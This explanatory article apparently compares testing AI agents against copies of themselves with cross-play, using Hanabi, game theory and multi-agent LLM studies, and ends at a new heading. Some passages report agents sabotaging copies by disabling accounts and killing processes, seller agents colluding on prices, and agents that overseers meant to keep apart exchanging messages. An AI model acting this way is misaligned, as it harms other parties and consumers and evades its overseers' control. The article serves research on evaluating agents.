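# Testing AI agents against copies of themselves as a guide to mixed populations

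## What it means to test an agent against copies of itself

An AI agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action, usually toward a goal that a person has set. Some agents play games or steer robots. Many recent ones combine a large language model (a system that produces text, such as Claude or GPT) with software that lets the model run commands, edit files and send messages. These agents increasingly encounter one another in shared code, in markets and on message boards, so developers and researchers want to know how an agent behaves around other agents.

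Testing how an agent behaves with others requires partners, and copies of the agent are the easiest to supply. A *copy test* is an evaluation in which every agent in the interaction is a copy of the agent under test. For example, five instances of one model might share a message board, or one program might play both hands of a card game. After release, though, the agent may deal with people and with agents that other developers built. How well its behavior with copies predicts its behavior with these other partners depends on the task, the partner and what the tester wants to know.

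### Policies, copies and self-play

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) defines a policy for games as a map from the stage of the game and the player's position to a probability for each action. Because several actions can have some probability, an agent with a fixed policy may act differently when it faces the same situation twice.

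A *copy* is another instance of the same trained model. It has the same weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns input into output, but it may have a different prompt (written instructions), role or memory. For example, forty copies of a model can include one manager and thirty-nine programmers.

The term *self-play* can refer to training or evaluation. In training, an agent improves by playing with copies or earlier versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews such methods for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In evaluation, the finished agent plays with copies of itself and the tester records the score. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a slightly wider definition. They count a score as self-play when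 agents play with the partner they trained with, and two players with different roles can train together without being copies. With language models, the term mostly loses its link to training. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), a study of the card game Hanabi, self-play means only that one model controls every player.

*Cross-play* tests agents from separate training runs, or different models, together in the same game. The *self-play–cross-play gap* is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score.

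In a *homogeneous team*, every agent runs on the same model. In a *mixed team*, the agents run on different models, often from different developers. A mixed team's *composition* is the list of its models and the number of agents running on each. *Emergence World* (2026) uses both kinds of team, placing ten agents in a simulated world under five conditions. Four conditions are homogeneous (all Claude, all GPT, all Grok or all Gemini) and one is mixed.

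### From copy to stranger

Partners differ in how much they share with the agent under test. From the most familiar to the least, they are:

1. a copy with the same weights and the same prompt;
2. a copy with the same weights and another prompt or role;
3. an agent from the same training method with another *seed*, the random starting number of a training run;
4. an agent from another training method;
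5. another developer's model;
6. a human.

Copies with the same prompt can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a run in which 30 agents on one model started together to build a game, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". Copies with different prompts can work against each other. In another Anthropic experiment, three instances of one model were each told to translate the same software into a different programming language, and at first none knew about the other two. Every model tested soon began to sabotage its copies' work, for instance by disabling their accounts or running scripts that repeatedly killed their processes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

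In reinforcement learning, where training a new partner is practical, researchers usually vary the seed or the method. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) distinguishes *intra-algorithm* cross-play, between agents trained independently with the same method, from *inter-algorithm* cross-play, between agents trained with different methods. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, explain that, ideally, several independent parties would each write their own version of a method from scratch. Because this takes too many resources, researchers almost always compromise by training one version several times with different seeds.

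Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tried several of these partners in one study. They had language models write programs that play Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can score up to 25 points. Each program then played with a copy of itself, with a program from a separate run of the same model under a reworded prompt, with bots that had learned from human games, and with a community-built bot that follows signaling rules popular among human players. For comparison they took IPPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that trains by self-play. These are the average scores of two-player teams when the models had no description of the human signaling rules:

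| Source of the playing program | With a copy | With a separate run | With bots trained on human games | With the community-built bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.00 | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |

Of these four agents, IPPO has the highest score with a copy of itself and the lowest average with every other partner, although its average with the human-trained bots is below GPT-5.6 Sol's by an amount within the noise. Anyone who chose among the four by their scores with copies would have picked the one that did worst with unfamiliar partners.

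Tests with people are rarer. Hu and colleagues described cross-play between trained agents as a convenient proxy for coordination with humans, and it remains the standard proxy. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check directly whether cross-play rankings hold with people, and presents a plan to do so with 100 participants.

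The list ranks partners by what they share with the agent, not by how hard they are to deal with. In the party game Werewolf, a hidden minority of werewolves plays against a majority of villagers. *SocialGym* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini werewolves won 37% of their games when the villagers were copies and 89% against the other models in a tournament. A copy with conflicting orders, as in Anthropic's translation experiment, may well be harder to deal with than a different model with compatible ones.

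### Cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive games

In game theory, a *game* is any interaction in which each party's result depends on what the others do. The parties' interests can coincide, conflict or partly overlap.

In a *cooperative* game, everyone receives the same reward. Suppose two agents in separate rooms each press a red or a blue button, and both earn one point if the colors match and nothing if they differ. Neither gains by misleading the other, and their only difficulty is choosing the same color.

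In a purely *competitive* game, one side's gain is the other's loss. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a small soccer match. Two agents move on a grid of four by five squares, and the one with the ball loses it by trying to enter the other's square. A goal gives the scorer +1 and the opponent -1. When two copies play this match, their rewards always add up to zero however well they play, so the pair's average reward does not measure their skill.

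In a *mixed-motive* game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who picks the row.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
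| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, but two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Repeating the game changes the problem, because a player's choice in one round can affect what its partner does later. DiGiovanni and Zell consider a partner that always repeats the agent's previous move. Against this partner, an agent earns about 1 per round if it always defects and 3 if it always cooperates. Anthropic had Claude agents play a repeated version in which they could send messages. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which lowered their total rewards.

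### Why copy tests are common

Most studies of how language-model agents behave in groups run every agent on a single base model, according to *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026), which warns that the resulting monocultures may not resemble real societies of agents. Large, recent studies do this too. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from five providers, each only in groups of five copies, and *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses homogeneous teams for its main evaluation.

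The time and money needed to test with other partners explain a good part of this. Thirteen models can form 13 homogeneous teams of five and 6,175 mixed ones, even before researchers vary prompts or repeat runs. In reinforcement learning, each new partner must be trained, which took Wolski and colleagues up to nine hours on a graphics processor for one agent in one card game. Human partners must be recruited and paid, and a language model that imitates a human user introduces its own errors. *MT-PingEval* (2026) avoids the imitation by giving two language models a task in which each holds private information, so both can simply try to do the task well.

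A developer also has easier access to its own models than to a rival's, including versions it has not released. It may have to pay for every call to a rival's model, and it cannot test against one the rival has not released.

Copies also help to isolate a cause. *SocialGym* includes a comparison of prompting methods in which a model given extra prompt text plays against the same model without it, so any difference in results is probably due to the text. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of groups that generate research ideas, kept one model per group and varied only the personas and the pattern of contact between them. With only one model per group, however, a loss of variety in the ideas might have come from the group's structure or from the model's inability to keep several personas apart. To address this doubt, the researchers had to run further experiments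 with a different model in each position.

When every agent in a team runs on the same model, the team's score can be attributed to that model. *Emergence World* keeps the population, tools and map the same across conditions and changes only the models behind the agents, so a difference between the all-Claude world and the all-Gemini world is easy to attribute to the models. When a mixed team fails, someone still has to work out which member caused the failure.

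### Copies as the target and copies as a proxy

Some AI systems are deployed as teams of copies, so testing them with copies of themselves tests the same kind of team that will be used. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, for example, describes 16 Claude instances that wrote a 100,000-line compiler for $20,000 in usage fees.

Anthropic also ran copies of an agent together in a search for software flaws. It gave 45 agents identical prompts and separate virtual machines, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents could coordinate on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on each submission. One swarm ran on Claude Mythos Preview and another on Claude Opus 4.8, so the searchers in each swarm were copies of one another. The Mythos Preview swarm found 266 vulnerabilities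 and the Opus 4.8 swarm found 41. Mythos Preview agents that worked alone on assigned pieces of code found 21, using about a quarter of the computing effort. About half of the Mythos Preview swarm's finds were outside the directories that the solitary agents had to search, and inside those directories the two approaches did about equally well for the effort spent. The benefit of teamwork is therefore uncertain, but the 266 figure directly measures what one swarm of Mythos Preview copies did on this job.

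In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and four colleagues (2026) described a much larger team at Anthropic. One lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They had a shared database, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 auxiliary results from an earlier proof. Anthropic had announced that earlier proof in September in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Dozens of agents running an internal research model had produced it in 11 days, with direction from a human researcher. Both teams were made up of copies of a single model by design, and a team working in closed sandboxes on its owner's project does not encounter outside agents.

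Even so, the test has to match the system in more than its weights. When Anthropic had swarms build a fantasy game, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the common version fell as the swarm grew from 10 to 80 agents, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so a trial with 10 copies would have been a poor guide to 80. Agents with a single owner may also run on different models. Eichhorn and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during evaluations found a way to exchange messages. Only about 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

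If an agent will meet strangers, testing it against copies of itself is a proxy for testing it against them. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, for example, between three and eight Claude agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, each with instructions to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny. This would be a fairly direct warning about a market where every seller used the same Claude model. For a market where sellers buy their agents from different developers, it is a reason to run the experiment with a mix of agents. Anthropic expects agents in the wild to vary more than its test groups did, since they will have different backgrounds and presumably "won't all be Claudes".

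Eichhorn and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their study, which gave groups of five copies a message board but no instruction to use it. GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, while Claude Opus 5.5 posted none. The researchers suspect that copies share habits that help them find one another and agree on a format, but they cannot say whether a model that stays silent among its copies would answer a post from a different model.

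## What a copy test measures and what it leaves out

### The score matrix

Suppose a tester pairs each of several trained agents with every agent in the group, including a copy of itself. The results form a square table, called the *score matrix* or cross-play matrix, with one row and one column per agent. The entry in row i and column j, M(i, j), is agent i's average score when its partner is agent j. Partners share one score in a cooperative game, but in other games each earns its own, so M(i, j) and M(j, i) can differ.

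Take the button game, in which two agents earn a point if they press the same color. Agents 1 and 2 always press red, and agent 3 always presses blue:

| | With agent 1 | With agent 2 | With agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | **1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 2** | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| **Agent 3** | 0 | 0 | **1** |

Copy tests fill in only the diagonal, shown in bold. All three scores there are perfect, but they don't show that agents 1 and 2 can work together while agent 3 can work with neither.

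In a table that pairs n agents with one another, the diagonal, where each agent meets its own copy, holds n of the n² cells, so its share shrinks as n grows. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained 30 agents to play Hanabi and ran all 900 pairings, of which 30 paired an agent with itself. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), 13 models played simultaneous-move games without communicating, and each model met only its own copies. The two-player games therefore covered 13 of the 169 possible pairings.

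In a cooperative game, the diagonal is at least a check on competence. Wolski and colleagues built 22 versions of one training method and discarded 11 because their agents scored too low even with the partners they had trained with. In a symmetric contest with a winner and a loser, the diagonal can't measure competence. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) explains that subtracting one half from every win rate makes the matrix antisymmetric, meaning M(i, j) = −M(j, i). Each diagonal cell must then equal its own negative, so it is zero, which corresponds to a 50% win rate whether the agent is a beginner or a champion.

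If the two sides have different roles, the win rate among copies can take any value, but it is hard to interpret. In *SocialGym*, werewolves won 90% of their games when Gemma3-12B played both sides and 50% when the larger Gemma3-27B did. Gemma3-12B may be a better werewolf or a worse villager, because the win rate depends on the model's skill in both roles as well as the game's balance.

### Self-play, cross-play and the gap between them

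Three numbers summarize the matrix:

- average self-play: SP = [M(1,1) + M(2,2) + … + M(n,n)] / n
- average cross-play: XP = [sum of M(i, j) over all i ≠ j] / [n(n − 1)]
- self-play–cross-play gap = SP − XP

In the button table, SP is 1, XP is 2/6 or about 0.33, and the gap is about 0.67. In the Hanabi results of Chirra and colleagues, the gap between scores with a copy and scores with a separately trained partner was 8.90 points for IPPO and 1.05 for Claude Fable 5.1. Where the two seats differ, for instance because one player moves first, Wolski and colleagues score each pair in both seatings and average the scores.

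Agents that score zero with every partner have a gap of zero, so a small gap does not show that agents play well. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a similar case for a related measure of how similar two agents are. When both agents score zero with their own partners and with each other, the measure is undefined, and the researchers set it to its maximum of 1 because both agents failed. Reports of the gap should therefore include the two averages.

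XP also gives every partner the same weight, which a real deployment will not. Yu and colleagues define cross-play more generally, as the expected score over some distribution of partners, and their results show that the choice of distribution matters. Agents trained with the VDN method averaged 7.70 with other VDN agents and 9.97 with agents from two other methods. Agents trained with SAD scored higher with their own kind, averaging 14.12 with other SAD agents and 11.32 with agents from other methods. Within each method, scores rose almost linearly with how often the new partner would have chosen the same action as the agent's own copy (correlations between 0.87 and 0.91).

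If every agent meets every other, each agent appears in many cells, so the cells are not independent and the usual confidence intervals are invalid. In one of the versions that Wolski and colleagues kept, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the rest, which affected 36 of the 56 off-diagonal cells. The researchers therefore used each agent in only one pairing per version when they estimated the uncertainty.

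### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues first measured the gap systematically in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They used the term *joint policy correlation* for the way policies that learn together come to depend on each other. They repeated one training experiment with different seeds, and each run produced a policy for player 1 and a policy for player 2. Then they paired every player 1 with every player 2 for 100 episodes and recorded each pair's total reward in a matrix. The diagonal shows the rewards for partners that trained together. These partners are not strictly copies, because each player had its own neural network.

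Their main game was laser tag. Two agents with a limited view move around a small map and shoot beams of light. An agent that hits the other twice earns a point, and the victim moves to a starting spot but loses no points, so the total reward counts the tags that both agents make. On one map, partners that had trained together earned 30.44 on average and partners from different runs earned 20.03. The researchers expressed the loss as a share of the diagonal average:

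(30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44 = 34.2%

All the agents were trained in the same way, with only the random seed changed. On two larger maps, where the agents could see less of their surroundings, the loss was over 60% on one and 71.7% on the other.

Two other games showed almost no loss. In one, the agents collect apples, and they averaged 147.34 with the training partner and 146.89 with a stranger. In the other, both agents earn a point once both have reached their destinations, and the averages were 108.73 and 106.32. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these games require no coordination, so each policy works with any partner. If they are right, a tester can learn something about the likely gap from the task alone, before training extra partners.

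### Two types in one population

The matrix describes pairs of agents, but many deployments will put an agent into a population. Suppose a large population contains two types of agent, A and B, which meet at random. Each cell below shows the payoff to the agent in that row.

| | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | a | b |
| **B** | c | d |

Let x be the share of type A. An A agent meets another A with probability x and earns a, or meets a B with probability 1 − x and earns b. On average it earns xa + (1 − x)b. By the same reasoning, a B agent earns xc + (1 − x)d. Weighting each by its share of the population gives the mean payoff:

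x[xa + (1 − x)b] + (1 − x)[xc + (1 − x)d] = x²a + x(1 − x)(b + c) + (1 − x)²d

The same calculation works for any number of types. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of methods for estimating a game's payoffs by simulation, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) write it as σᵀMσ, where M is the payoff matrix and σ lists each type's share of the population.

A tester who has run only copy tests knows a and d. The obvious forecast for the mixed population is their weighted average, xa + (1 − x)d. Subtracting it from the true mean leaves

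x(1 − x)(b + c − a − d)

The factor x(1 − x) depends only on the population's composition. It is zero when every agent is the same type and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at an even split. The factor in the second bracket compares what unlike partners earn together with what like partners earn, and it is zero only when b + c = a + d. Copy tests don't measure b or c, so the tester can't determine the size or direction of the error.

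In the first example, type A always presses red and type B always presses blue. These incompatible conventions can easily arise when nothing in the game favors either color. Then a = d = 1 and b = c = 0. At x = 0.5, the forecast is 1 but the actual mean is 0.5, because half of all meetings are between unlike agents and all of those fail.

Suppose that type A always cooperates and type B always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1. Among copies, cooperators earn 3 and defectors earn 1, so a copy test ranks cooperators first. In an even mixture, cooperators earn 1.5 and defectors earn 3, so the ranking reverses. Averaging the two copy-test scores still gives a fairly good forecast of the mean payoff, 2 against an actual 2.25. Defectors earn more in any mixture, because when a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 3x and defectors earn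 1 + 4x.

The mean payoff, 1 + 3x − x², rises as the share of cooperators, x, increases from 0 to 1. Cooperators are therefore the right choice for someone who selects the agents for the whole population, as the copy test suggests, but not for someone who selects a single agent to earn as much as possible among partners whose behavior is fixed.

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, in effect tested this forecast on language models. Their agents play a survival game in teams of three (a warrior, a forager and a miner), and some tasks require several agents to act together or in quick succession. For six mixed teams, they compared each team's score with the mean of the scores its three models had earned in teams of copies. Coordination scores were lower than that mean in all six teams, by 3.3 percentage points on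 average. Scores on the game's ordinary tasks were higher in five of the six teams, and averaged 1.1 points higher across all six. The total was only 0.8 points lower, so the forecast would look nearly right from the total alone, but only because the two errors partly offset each other. Six teams in one game are a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge.

Mixed groups can also do much better than copy tests predict. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) tested groups of agents on questions in formal logic. Groups of eight that mixed several models were up to 14.28 percentage points more accurate than the best single-model group of that size, not just the average one. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), mixing models made the agents' guesses more varied but did not improve the group's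 result. Variety probably helps most when agents pool their answers and can correct one another's mistakes, and least when they have to coordinate their actions.

### More than two seats

When three or more agents interact at once, a table of pairs is not enough, because an agent's payoff depends on the whole group. The table then needs one row per composition. Wellman and colleagues give a small complete example in which three bidders compete for three items sold one after another. The highest bidder wins each item and pays its own bid. Every bidder follows one of three strategies: it bids 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of its collection. These are the average payoffs over 10,000 simulations of each group, with the homogeneous groups in bold:

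| Strategies in the group | Payoff at 30% | Payoff at 50% | Payoff at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30%, 30%, 30%** | **51.5** | – | – |
| 30%, 30%, 50% | 44.7 | 44.2 | – |
| 30%, 30%, 70% | 39.8 | – | 28.9 |
| 30%, 50%, 50% | 36.9 | 40.9 | – |
| 30%, 50%, 70% | 32.0 | 37.6 | 27.0 |
| 30%, 70%, 70% | 28.0 | – | 25.6 |
| **50%, 50%, 50%** | – | **36.8** | – |
| 50%, 50%, 70% | – | 33.3 | 25.6 |
| 50%, 70%, 70% | – | 29.9 | 23.9 |
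| **70%, 70%, 70%** | – | – | **22.0** |

Against copies of itself, the 30% strategy earns far more than the others, since everyone bids low and the winners pay little. In a group with one bidder of each kind, the 50% bidder earns the most. The 30% bidder in that group earns 32.0 and would earn 33.3 if it switched to 50%. The copy-test forecast for the group's mean is 36.8, but the actual mean is 32.2.

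Ten rows are easy to simulate, but the number grows fast. With k models and n interchangeable seats, the number of compositions is the binomial coefficient C(n + k − 1, n). Five models in five seats give 126 compositions, of which 5 are homogeneous. Guo and colleagues ran those 5 and one mixed team with a seat for each model, covering 6 of the 126. Four models in ten seats give 286 compositions, of which 4 are homogeneous, and *Emergence World* covers those 4 and one more. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the all-Grok and all-GPT-5-mini worlds each lost all ten agents, the all-Gemini world kept all ten, and the mixed world kept three. That mixed world is one of 282 possible mixtures, and there is no reason to expect the others to have the same result.

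If the players have different roles, the score also depends on which model plays which role. When Tessera and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the warrior alongside two smaller Gemma models, the team scored 5.0% on coordination. When they rotated the roles so that Gemini was the miner, the team scored 8.6%. These models averaged 11.9% when each played with copies of itself. Lanctot and colleagues calculate that a four-player game with five training runs has 5⁴ = 625 combinations of players, only 5 of which are teams that trained together. They suggest sampling from the rest when there are too many to run.

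Researchers who study simple trading programs can sometimes test every mix of strategies. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) simulated markets with 16 traders on each side in every possible ratio of strategies, because a strategy's success can depend heavily on the ratio. Each ratio was run 100 times, for a total of about two million trading days. *Which Trading Agent is Best?* (2020) describes a simulated market in which a strategy called AA outperformed its rival ZIP as a small minority, but ZIP did better once more than half the traders used AA. The two-type model allows for such a switch. Type A's lead over type B is x(a − c) + (1 − x)(b − d), so if a − c and b − d have opposite signs, the leader changes at some value of x. In that case neither agent is better at every ratio, and a single test at an even split would also be misleading.

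### Levels, rankings and the effects of rule changes

Testers may use a copy test to predict the *level* of an outcome, such as the score a mixed team will reach, to get a *ranking* of several agents so they can pick one, or to predict the *effect of a change in the rules*, such as whether a message board will help. A copy test can be good at one of these and bad at another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, it gave a nearly correct mean but ranked the agents backwards.

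Robotics researchers face a similar problem when they test in simulation and hope the results hold for real robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses three measures. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between simulated and real scores is to a straight line. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores. The third measure weights each wrongly ordered pair by the real difference between the two, so swapping two nearly equal scores counts for little. All three would work for comparing copy tests with cross-play, but none would detect a constant error. A proxy that rated every agent ten points too high would still have a perfect Pearson correlation. Checking whether the scores are at the right level also requires the plain difference between proxy and real scores.

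On rankings, the laser-tag experiments contain a clear reversal. Lanctot and colleagues compared agents that had each learned alongside one partner with agents from a second method, which trains against a mixture of earlier policies:

| Laser-tag map | First method, training partner | Second method, training partner | First method, stranger | Second method, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 30.44 | 28.20 | 20.03 | 26.63 |
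| small3 | 23.06 | 27.00 | 9.06 | 23.45 |
| small4 | 20.15 | 18.72 | 5.71 | 15.90 |

On two of the three maps, the first method wins with the training partner and loses with strangers. Testing with a different partner does not guarantee a correct ranking either. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of a card game with hidden cards, ranked 20 agents among trained agents and again against two language models. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.12. All 20 agents had qualified for a playoff, and correlations tend to be weaker among agents of similar strength. Still, their win rates against the language models varied from 82.5% to 92.8%, a range too wide to be noise.

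Two populations can reach the same level of cooperation for different reasons, so a test that matches the level may still fail to predict the effect of a rule change. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that groups of language models had overall cooperation rates partly similar to those of human groups, but the individual agents responded to their neighbors' choices differently from people. A new rule that changes what the neighbors do could therefore make the two groups' cooperation rates diverge. A test that gets the level wrong may still be useful if its errors stay constant. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) argues that a simulation is useful for choosing between models if changes in the simulated score go along with changes in the real one. If they do not, researchers cannot tell whether an apparent improvement will help or hurt.

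When Tessera and colleagues removed the message channel from teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro copies, the coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%. A mixed team might lose less if its members had never understood one another's messages well, or more if messages were their only way to agree on a plan. In the button game, a copy test can miss a rule's effect entirely. If a new rule lets one player announce its color before they press, and the other player follows, two copies gain nothing because they already match, and their score stays at 1. In the even mixture of red and blue agents, the same rule raises the mean score from 0.5 to 1.

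## Cooperative games: conventions that only copies share

An agent that always presses red and an agent that always presses blue each have a *convention*, an arbitrary rule that works only if the partner follows it too. Learning agents develop conventions without anyone programming them, because an agent that trains with a copy of itself can settle on any rule that the copy also learns.

### How joint training settles an arbitrary choice

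Hu and colleagues illustrate the process with the *lever game*, which works like the button game but with ten identical levers instead of two colors.

Suppose the two agents learn together by trial and error. If the partner pulls a lever with probability q, an agent that pulls the same lever earns q on average. At first both agents pull levers almost at random, so each lever earns about 0.1. But the random seed makes the start slightly uneven, so the partner may pull lever 4 with probability 0.12. Lever 4 then earns the agent slightly more than the others, so the agent learns to pull it more often. As a result, lever 4 earns more for the partner too, and the partner also pulls it more often. Eventually both agents always pull lever 4 and earn 1 point every time. With another seed, they might have settled on lever 7.

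Once the pair has settled on a lever, an agent that switches alone earns nothing, so neither has a reason to explore further. Two agents from separate training runs choose the same lever only by chance, one time in ten. The average score is therefore 1 in self-play, which is all a copy test measures, and about 0.1 in cross-play.

Now suppose that one of the ten levers pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1. Two strangers have no way to agree on one of the nine identical levers, so if both choose among those at random, they earn 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. They should instead choose the 0.9 lever, which both can identify independently because it is the only one that differs, and earn 0.9. Training that maximizes the reward of a pair learning together never settles on that lever, because the pair can agree on one that pays 1.

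Hu and colleagues ran this version with 30 seeds. Agents trained by self-play scored 1 point with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs. Agents trained with Other-Play, a method designed to discourage arbitrary choices, pulled the 0.9 lever with every partner. A copy test would rank the self-play agents higher, 1 to 0.9, although they score about an eighth as much as the Other-Play agents when each is paired with agents trained the same way in other runs.

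A mismatch can also score worse than zero. In an example from *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025), two chess players greet each other with either a handshake or a fist bump and score +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. A pair that always shakes hands scores +1, as does a pair that always bumps fists, but a player from one pair matched with a player from the other scores −1. Muglich and colleagues add that agents can form overly specific conventions even in games where no two options are interchangeable. A tester therefore can't rule out the problem by checking the rules for interchangeable options.

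### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi gives agents much more room to invent conventions. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the players try to build one stack per color in ascending order. In the two-player game each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. On each turn a player does one of three things:

- give a hint, which points out all of the partner's cards of one color or one rank and uses up one of eight shared tokens;
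- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card doesn't fit on a stack.

The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the color and rank of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. A person who learns that one card is red may conclude that it is ready to play, since the partner would otherwise have had little reason to mention it. Agents that train together can agree on any meaning for a hint.

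Bard and colleagues trained agents with ACHA, a method in which one neural network learns to play every seat. Its best two-player agent averaged 22.73 points with itself. They took the ten best agents from 50 independent runs, added one agent trained by a different method, and had every pair play 1,000 games. Every agent scored 20 or more with its own copy, but scores dropped sharply with other partners, and some agents scored essentially zero with all of them. Results were similar in the four-player game, where one agent joined three copies of another.

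The agents' habits explain the failures. After a color hint, one ACHA agent discarded its fourth card between 37% and 45% of the time, whichever color the partner named, compared with 10% of the time overall. Another used the color of the hint to tell its partner which card to play. If the second agent gives the first a color hint that means "play this card", the first may well discard its fourth card.

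The scoring rule somewhat exaggerates the failures. Bard and colleagues gave a team zero points if it lost all three lives, even if it had already played many cards correctly. An average near zero means that almost every game ended in three mistakes, which is still very poor for agents that score above 20 with their copies.

Hu and colleagues found the same problem with SAD, another learning method. They trained 12 agents for each of four versions of SAD, varying the seed and network size. The four versions averaged between 23.93 and 24.09 with their training partners, so a copy test could not have shown which versions would score best with other agents. When paired with other agents of the same version, they averaged 2.52, 15.32, 17.65 and 22.07.

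### Seeds that agree and partners that don't

The extra agent in Bard and colleagues' experiment was trained with Rainbow, a learning method first developed for Atari video games. Rainbow agents from separate runs learned nearly the same strategy. They mostly hinted at ranks, usually to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect the strategies were so similar partly because the agents remembered only the last action, which limited the strategies they could learn.

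Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, measured how compatible such agents are. Five Rainbow agents did slightly better with one another, averaging 18.80, than with their own copies, averaging 18.55. Anyone who tested them only with agents trained from other seeds would have concluded that they could work with strangers.

The researchers then paired the agents with seven programs that follow handwritten rules, most of them inspired by human play. The five Rainbow agents averaged between 3.69 and 4.67 points. Two of the seven programs play badly by design, one by choosing moves at random and the other by taking reckless risks. With the other five programs, the Rainbow agents averaged only 5.9 points, while those programs averaged 14.6 with their own copies. The Rainbow agents shared a convention that was of little use with other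 partners.

A similar drop appeared with people. Hu and colleagues tested a published SAD agent with 20 members of a board game club. It averaged 9.15 with them, compared with 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their seed, even though the teams with people kept their points when they ran out of lives. The players were not experts, so their skill probably explains some of the drop.

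Testing agents with other seeds sometimes also predicts how well they will do with partners trained using someone else's code. Wolski and colleagues kept 11 versions of Other-Play and tested their agents on the cooperative card game Yokai. Agents averaged 4.89 with other seeds of the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions. But this was only one game, and all the versions followed the same published method, whereas Canaan and colleagues' rule-based programs worked on different principles from Rainbow.

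Copy tests can also underrate an agent. Canaan and colleagues trained a Rainbow agent with a rule-based program named IGGI, which plays only cards that are certain to be safe. The agent scored 11.01 with IGGI and 0.37 with its own copy. IGGI mostly hints at playable cards and never acts on a misleading hint. The researchers suggest that the agent therefore learned to treat every hint as reliable but never learned to avoid giving bad ones, so two such agents play very badly together. Another agent, trained with all seven programs, averaged 10.38 with them and 5.62 with its copy. A low score with copies may therefore be a poor measure of an agent built to work with a particular partner.

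### Cooking with people

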